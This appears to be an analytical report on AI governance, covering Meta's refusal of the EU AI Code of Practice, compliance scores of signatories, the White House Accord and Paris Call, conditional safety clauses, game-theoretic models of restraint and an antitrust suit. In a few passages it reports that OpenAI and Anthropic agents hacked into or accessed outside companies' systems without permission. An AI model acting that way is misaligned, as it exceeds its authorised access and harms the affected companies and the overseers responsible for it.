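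The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Mistral and other European companies had also been critical, asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act, which the Commission declined. Mistral still signed the code, so complaints about a rule are a poor guide to whether a company will refuse it.

When Meta announced its decision, OpenAI had already said it would sign, but Google and Anthropic had not said whether they would, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said three days later that it would sign. Google did the same on 30 July, but warned that the act and the code could slow Europe's use of AI, and that parts of them might expose trade secrets or depart from EU copyright law. Microsoft and Amazon were also on the list of signatories the Commission published at the start of August.

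Google is the most informative case because it competed with Meta, shared some of its concerns, and had seen it refuse, but still signed less than two weeks later. This is evidence that Meta's refusal did not lead Google to refuse.

Google had little to gain by following Meta in refusing to sign the EU's code of practice. The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code, so Google would still have had to assess and reduce the risks of its models. A refusal might spread more easily if it freed a company from those duties.

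### xAI's partial signature

On 31 July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts of the act and the code would harm innovation. Its complaint resembled Meta's, and Meta's example may have made it easier for xAI to sign only in part. But xAI didn't cite Meta, and any developer that trains on large amounts of copyrighted text has its own reason to dislike copyright rules.

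The code's division into chapters seems to have helped. If the Commission had offered a single text, xAI might have declined the safety commitments along with the rest. This supports Gilligan's argument that members can take on different duties without weakening each other's. But Meta could also have signed the safety chapter alone and chose not to. Either it objected to that chapter too, or it wanted to protest more clearly against the whole approach.

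Concerns about xAI's conduct continued after it signed the safety chapter. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X over sexualized images people had made with Grok, xAI's model. The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, so it doesn't show whether xAI has kept its promises under the code.

### What the Commission does about non-signatories

A company that declines to sign the code has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. In guidelines published on the day of Meta's announcement, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their own measures with the code's. The code can still influence what these companies do, because officials can use it as a standard for judging their measures.

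Kroet writes that companies outside the code will face more inspections. The Commission gave a milder warning, of more requests for information and for access to their models. It explained that it would know less about how these companies were complying, so the extra scrutiny is not formally a punishment. The Commission also said it might take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

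Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% of 2024 revenue would be about $5 billion. A fine that large is unlikely for a first or minor violation, and refusing to sign is not a violation.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so for the first year after Meta's refusal it could not back its threat of closer scrutiny with fines. It also said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

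By December 2026 the Commission had held its new powers for four months, too short a time to show whether refusing the code has serious consequences. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years to fine X after opening its investigation. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the AI Act, including Llama 4, Meta's main model when the company refused the code.

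Because of this delay, other developers could not yet tell whether the Commission would leave Meta alone or was only waiting for its powers to take effect. They may draw a different lesson from Meta's refusal once officials decide their first cases.

It is also hard to tell whether companies that signed have since done less than they promised. Their detailed safety reports go to the Commission, which has to protect trade secrets, and the public sees at most a summary. The early signatures show that the refusal didn't stop others from joining, but not how well those companies have complied.

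### The accord that Meta's chief executive drafted

Fourteen months after refusing the European code, Meta took a leading part in another framework, the White House Accord. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026), which cites Semafor and Politico, reports that Mark Zuckerberg got the idea from a conversation with House speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and circulated the draft. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then helped gather support.

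Under the accord, companies should set up four layers of oversight, according to Hindustan Times. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator also examines them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which could later become law.

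Meta's willingness to promise outside checks suggests that it had not objected to every form of them in Europe. The two frameworks differ more in who can act on the results. In Europe a regulator can demand information and impose a fine, while the American approach, as Basu (2026) sums it up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, is to tell companies to police themselves. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* calls the accord's text thin on details and says it is unclear whether a proposed oversight committee could make binding decisions.

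Meta may also have changed its mind about the risks between July 2025 and September 2026. But the pattern fits Downs and colleagues' argument that parties accept commitments more readily when nobody can enforce them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed, according to The Next Web. Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later, so its not signing here doesn't show a general dislike of safety commitments. Bezos no longer runs Amazon day to day and may not have come to commit the company to anything. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", so other companies may expect to join a later version.

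It is too early to say whether the absence of Microsoft and Amazon weakened the six signatories' compliance, and the accord has so far produced no good evidence either way. The six signed together, so none of them had time to see how the others would respond to a refusal. What they promised also happens mostly inside the company, where outsiders can't easily see whether an audit team has lost staff or a board committee has stopped asking difficult questions.

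### Google and Meta outside the Paris Call

The Paris Call asks developers for more public information than the accord does. According to the French government, as reported by ABC Color, developers promise to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to have ways of shutting the models down, to strengthen their internal oversight, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models. The evaluations are to cover cyberattacks, loss of human control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

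Governments also have duties, and they plan to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. A company could see this legal clarity as a benefit of the Paris Call, but it would get it without signing.

Like the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call sets no common limit on risk. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call is too weak. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor who spoke to Global News, supported the Call's contents but doubted that voluntary promises would work without regulators to follow them up.

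Google and Meta had both accepted outside audits in the accord, so independent evaluation alone probably doesn't explain their absence in Paris. They may have disliked the promise to disclose more, or wanted to avoid supporting an international process that their government opposed. They may also still be deciding.

The American government's position is clearer. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He said this seven weeks before the Paris meeting, so it shows his government's general attitude but may not explain its decision about this text.

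OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration even though the American government declined to. In December, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, acknowledged that the American administration took a different position but said that American companies backed such initiatives. ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026) reports his remarks and still counts six states behind the declaration. So a government's refusal doesn't necessarily keep its companies out, although it may have influenced Google and Meta.

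We cannot tell from the signatures what OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft will do if Google and Meta stay out for good. The developers signed on the same day and had little time to change their conduct by early December. The repository of test results could eventually provide evidence of how they respond, if signatories publish comparable findings for each new model. Results missing from the repository after a rival's release would be much more informative than the list of signatories.

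### How well signatories kept an earlier promise

There is more evidence on how well companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight of them, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The Seoul commitments later repeated much of the list, so the companies' record on it is also some evidence about the Seoul commitments.

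In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories in 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect threats from its own staff. A company received one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

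The table shows the results by when each company signed.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%, so the lower figure is probably a misprint.

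Companies that signed earlier generally scored higher. They had more time to publish evidence before the researchers' cutoff at the end of 2024, while Apple had only five months. But the companies that signed in September had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores. The Forum's technical reports may have helped them, or the Forum may have attracted companies that were already doing more.

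As with Responsible Care, companies did best where a promise also served their own interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 of the 16 showed nothing about how they protected their model weights. The average score for protecting weights was 17%. (Another figure in the paper, 22.9%, is higher than its own company scores allow.)

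The scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. A company may protect its model weights well but keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves. The scores can also be too high. Companies that didn't make images, video or audio received full marks for labeling them. Meta received a point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

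Martin-Bariteau's view that voluntary standards haven't worked is only partly right. A year and a half after the first companies signed, the average signatory could show that it had met about half of the study's indicators. But some signatories would have tested their models and described what the models could do anyway. Because the study scored no companies that hadn't signed, it can't show how much the promises changed.

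### Signatories and refusers on the same practices

Later gradings include developers outside the frameworks. In July 2025, earlier in the week that Meta refused the European code, SaferAI, a French non-profit that endorsed the Paris Call in 2026, rated how five companies managed risk. Meta scored 22%, slightly above Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%, both of which were about to sign the code's safety chapter. Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 33%.

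The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, asks a panel of experts to grade developers. It published one set of grades in July 2025, just before the decisions on the European code, and another in December. The table gives the overall scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

| Developer | Seoul | European safety chapter | July 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
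|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | 2.64 | 2.67 | +0.03 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | 2.10 | 2.31 | +0.21 |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | 1.76 | 2.08 | +0.32 |
| xAI | Signed | Signed | 1.23 | 1.17 | −0.06 |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | 1.06 | 1.10 | +0.04 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed | Not signed | 0.62 | 1.12 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | 0.37 | 1.02 | +0.65 |

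The three highest-scoring companies had signed both frameworks, but they were already ahead before the European code existed. Careful companies may be more willing to sign. Signing was a poor guide to scores among the lower-scoring companies. In December, xAI, Zhipu, Meta and DeepSeek scored within 0.15 points of each other, though they had made very different choices about the two frameworks.

The scores of the four companies that signed the safety chapter rose by about 0.13 points on average, while Meta's barely changed. If Meta's refusal had quickly weakened the signers' compliance, their scores should have fallen. The two Chinese companies, which didn't sign the chapter, improved most, but they started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

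This is modest evidence against a rapid decline. Five months is a short time, small changes may reflect what the panel happened to notice, and the grades cover many practices besides those in the code. The grades also rely heavily on what companies publish, so if the developers had cut a week from their private testing to keep up with Meta, their scores might have stayed the same.

A third grading, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, does show a decline. The index measures how much developers disclose about their models, and its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell, but so did OpenAI's and Mistral's, and both of those companies had signed the whole European code. The researchers had also changed the questions and the set of companies, so part of the fall may not reflect a change in conduct. Stronger competition could have made all three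 companies more secretive, regardless of their views on the code.

Some organizations follow the practices in an agreement without signing it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks. At the time, several companies that had promised such a framework in Seoul still hadn't produced one. Meta had published a framework five months before it turned down the European code.

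A high grade doesn't show that a developer has its models under control. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers in all of these rankings except Stanford's, had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Such incidents are a better measure of safety than published policies, but only if every developer reports them. A company that says nothing may have had no incidents, may not have noticed them, or may have kept them secret. If some developers don't report incidents, ranking developers by known incidents would count against those that keep their promise to report.

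## Safety commitments that depend on what rival developers do

Several AI developers have stated in advance how a rival's conduct could change their own safety practices. These conditional commitments can lead a developer to relax its safeguards because a rival has none, or to adopt a protection because a rival already has it.

### Clauses that let a developer do less

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards for models that could cause severe harm, but it lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

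Google DeepMind was less specific in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some protections achieve much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own use of them may depend on what the others do.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. From October 2024, its Responsible Scaling Policy made an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, ended the pledge, and Anthropic now makes no promise to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

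| Policy | What rivals do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protections | Leave out some protections |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Stay close behind, or ahead | Continue where it once promised to pause |

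Refusing to sign a declaration would not by itself trigger OpenAI's clause, because the refuser would also have to release a dangerous system without safeguards. Anthropic's policy can apply even when no one has refused a commitment, because a careful competitor close behind also removes Anthropic's lead.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 can also make the company's commitments depend on what rivals do, though it doesn't mention careless rivals. It reserves its most severe rating for a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model may no longer qualify for that rating.

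The companies' main reason is that one developer's safeguards achieve little once attackers can use another's unprotected model. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will be less able to do useful safety research.

Critics reply that these clauses themselves let the least careful developer set the standard. The clauses also leave each company to judge when its rivals' behavior justifies relaxing a costly safeguard, even though the company profits from relaxing it.

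The companies' argument is much stronger for misuse than for accidents. A developer can reduce the risk that its own AI agents will break into someone's computers even if its rivals are careless. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stronger safeguards at Anthropic could have prevented harm in those cases, whatever its rivals did.

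### How one refusal can set off a chain

Suppose developers A, B and C each test a new model for 12 weeks before release. C then refuses to keep testing for that long, because it wants to release its models six weeks before B. B's policy allows it to shorten its testing as long as it tests for two weeks longer than C. A has the same rule, but applies it to B, its closest competitor.

C cuts its testing to six weeks, so B moves to eight and A to ten. But C is now only two weeks faster than B, so it cuts its testing again. The table shows the weeks of testing after each round.

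| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| First round | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Second round | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Third round | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A and B have followed their policies throughout, and each still tests for longer than the developer it watches. A has cut its testing by two-thirds without ever responding to C directly.

A fixed minimum would stop the chain of cuts. If B promises to test for at least eight weeks, C can still cut its testing to six weeks and then to two, but B stays at eight and A at ten.

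Requiring a developer to present evidence before relaxing could prevent the chain from starting. Otherwise, a rumor about C might be enough for B to relax. Under this rule, B might have to show that C's model has the same dangerous abilities and that C tests it for only six weeks. If C's model turns out to be less capable, B has no grounds to relax and A has nothing to respond to.

If B has to announce its plan publicly a month in advance, its customers and regulators have time to object before the change takes effect. But notice alone may not stop the chain, because A also learns sooner that it may relax.

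Finally, the developers need a way to restore the original commitment. Suppose an accident persuades C to return to 12 weeks of testing. If A's and B's exceptions expire once the reason for them has gone, both return to 12 weeks as well. Otherwise A could stay at four weeks and B at two, even though C is back at 12.

OpenAI's clause includes a burden of proof and public notice. Its promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is only a relative floor, like the one that let B fall from 12 weeks to two. The condition about overall risk could work as a fixed floor, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and each small cut in safeguards may add little to a risk that a rival has already raised. The clause also doesn't say when OpenAI would restore its safeguards.

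### Matching a stricter rival

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks worse.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a three-step proposal. First, outside evaluators would work inside every leading developer, with access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree to limit the rate of progress, with permission under antitrust law. The last step is to coordinate with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and possibly extending to a full pause.

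Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting independent evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to admit them too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but Alberto mentions no such promise from them.

OpenAI's pledge shows that a developer may follow a rival's stricter practice as well as a laxer one. But using evaluators doesn't necessarily delay a product, so that practice may be much easier to match than a slowdown. OpenAI also had its own reasons to accept outside scrutiny after its agents attacked another company's systems that summer.

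Both companies later signed the White House Accord, as did Google, SpaceXAI and Meta. The accord calls for an outside auditor, who may see much less than an evaluator who works at the company every day, so the accord may have spread only a weaker version of the pledge.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article in The American Conservative that opposes the plan. This is a concrete step, but an evaluator that earns so much from one client may hesitate to criticize it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them.

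Meta did not join the September endorsements. According to a September 2026 ETV Bharat report, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. The White House Accord, which he signed, likewise makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Meta's position therefore allows for restraint, but not for restraint that depends on an agreement with rivals.

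Some critics distrust the proposal because it came from Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can make AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The American Conservative adds that new rules would burden small companies more than established ones. These are good reasons not to let Anthropic write the rules, but they don't show that slowing down would be a mistake.

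Verification is a more practical difficulty. The New Indian Express contrasts the limits Amodei wants with the SALT arms treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. A data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Embedded evaluators could help because they would see what the computers are doing.

### When two firms hold back

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. In their model, each firm chooses a speed from zero (a pause) to one (the fastest possible). A firm's capability is its total progress so far.

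A safety threshold also rises, at a constant speed g between zero and one. It represents how much capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and institutions. There is a risk of disaster only if the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it the firm gets. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

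Suppose both firms start at the threshold. If both stay at the threshold forever as it rises, each firm's total payoff, in multiples of its starting profits, is 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race forever, each firm's payoff is 1/(r − (α − β) + h), where h, the effective disaster rate, summarizes the danger of racing in a single number. The table varies h in one of the paper's examples, where α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2.

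| Disaster rate h | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both hold back | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Either |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Holding back |

A firm does better by racing than by holding back when h is below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 here. Neither firm will then keep to the threshold.

Racing stops being stable when h is above (1 − g)α, or 1. The leading firm then gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps racing, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the profits it gives up.

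When the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather hold back together, but each will race if it expects the other to. For example, at a disaster rate of 0.9, a firm that starts slightly ahead gets 0.345 by racing immediately, and 0.340 if it waits for its rival to catch up and both then race. Waiting is worthwhile only if the rival will also slow down once it has caught up.

In the model, the leader gives up its lead by waiting while the follower catches up. The critics' complaint that slowing down would protect the leader applies more to an agreement that limited every company to the same speed, because that would preserve the lead.

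Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 in the example above, their formula implies that restraint can last only if the delay is at most about 0.6 units of time. One unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. With a longer delay, a firm can secretly build so large a lead that its rival would respond too late to deter it. Evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay, so OpenAI's matching pledge could make a later agreement to slow down easier to keep.

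### A third firm that keeps racing

The paper's model has only two firms, but a third firm, C, could change the result because the risk depends on whichever firm is most advanced. Suppose A and B are at the threshold while C is half a unit behind and races. The threshold rises half as fast as C does, so C reaches it after one unit of time. From then on, A and B can't keep the world below the threshold by holding back.

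They would also lose heavily by trying. Even against a single, equally advanced rival that races, a firm that keeps to the threshold gets about 0.26 in the example, compared with 0.34 if it races too. A profit-seeking firm would therefore stop keeping to the threshold. If C has too few chips to advance faster than the threshold, C never catches up with it, and A and B can keep to it without C.

A and B could instead threaten to race if C does. In one version of the two-firm model, this kind of threat keeps both firms from racing. They hold back until one breaks the agreement, after which both race forever. A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards could similarly deter other developers from refusing to commit.

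But the threat works only if C fears a race. If C thinks the disaster rate is 0.3 while A and B think it is 0.9, C expects 0.43 from a race and 0.40 from joint restraint, so the threat doesn't deter it. Carrying out the threat would then leave three firms racing instead of one. Evidence that raises C's estimate of the danger would be more useful, as it would with the developer discussed earlier, which refused because it thought the danger was exaggerated.

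The model may also understate what A and B can achieve. If each developer's AI system can cause an accident, two careful developers reduce the total risk even when a third is ahead of them. The model omits this effect and any concern the firms might have for people other than their shareholders.

### How quickly a refuser catches up

How long careful developers can wait depends on how quickly others catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies this for two countries that pause the development of more capable AI. One is six months behind the other and makes progress through its own research and by learning the leader's ideas as they spread.

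In Gan's main example, if the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower catches up in 12 months. This takes more than six months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The leader can therefore tolerate a follower that openly refuses to stop, but only for a limited time.

A pause by both countries can last longer, but either could secretly break it. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If the follower resumed research after one year, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months. The pause therefore becomes easier to break over time, even though the leader stays just as far ahead.

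Inspections can deter cheating if they find it in time. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. A 32% chance of discovery before the follower catches up is enough to make cheating unprofitable. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must search harder to keep the same chance of discovery. After 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost as much as the countries gain by cooperating, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

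The table shows what happens when the follower relies more on its own research. The follower's research speed is given relative to the leader's at the same level of capability, and the other figures are in months.

| Follower's own research speed | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| 42% | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
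| 100% | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | Cannot begin |

The leading AI developers may be closer to the lower rows, since several have large data centers and their own research staff. If so, a group that pauses could tolerate a holdout for months rather than years. The numbers are only illustrative, because Gan takes many of them from a fictional scenario and chooses the countries' payoffs himself.

In the main example, halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower also promises to match the leader's safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, because cooperating becomes more valuable. A matching pledge can therefore prolong the agreement even if it doesn't slow anyone down.

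Gan also finds that restraint can be worthwhile even when the other side refuses it. In his simulation, a race between the two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% when both pause. But this result assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the transition to far more capable AI. If, instead of pausing, the leader slows down only when its own monthly risk reaches a limit, the chance is 97%, higher than in the race, because the follower catches up when the models are at their most dangerous.

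### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

A developer can usually decide on its own to test a model for longer or release it later, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally riskier. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and developers compete partly by improving their models quickly.

Safety isn't a reliable defense against an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because antitrust law doesn't let competitors justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

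Companies that jointly punish a refuser can also break the law. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue after an industry association denied it a seal of approval and gas companies refused to supply fuel for its burners. AI developers that jointly cut off a refuser's access to chips or customers could face a similar claim. Courts allow some joint refusals to deal, and much depends on whether the group controls something its competitors need.

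Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

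The plaintiffs must show that the companies reached an agreement. Their main evidence is that the other three leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that they endorsed "variations" of his request, which may help the companies argue that they never agreed on common terms.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when the leading developers signed a statement about competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This seems to be the letter that Fudenberg and Koh attribute to 1,386 employees of AI companies. If so, it is weaker evidence of coordination between the developers, since employees who sign a letter don't necessarily commit their employers.

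The court has not yet decided whether the companies broke the law. The plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI could begin reassuring the public without waiting for a waiver. Both can be right, because they may mean different measures. OpenAI can admit evaluators on its own, but a shared limit on speed requires an agreement.

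The signatories of the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this promise could be the most important part of the accord if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted. But the accord has no legal weight, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). It may make federal officials less likely to object to the meetings, but it can't stop subscribers from suing.

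Companies in many industries meet to write technical standards, and developers could probably use the meetings to agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. Nothing in the reported terms permits them to agree on release dates, limit how fast they improve their models, or punish a company that stays away. The meetings could therefore help a developer prove that a rival's safeguards are weaker, but each company would still set its own minimum safeguards.

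A law could set the same minimum safety standards and penalties for all developers without them having to agree with each other. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to slow development because it would cover companies that are "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".
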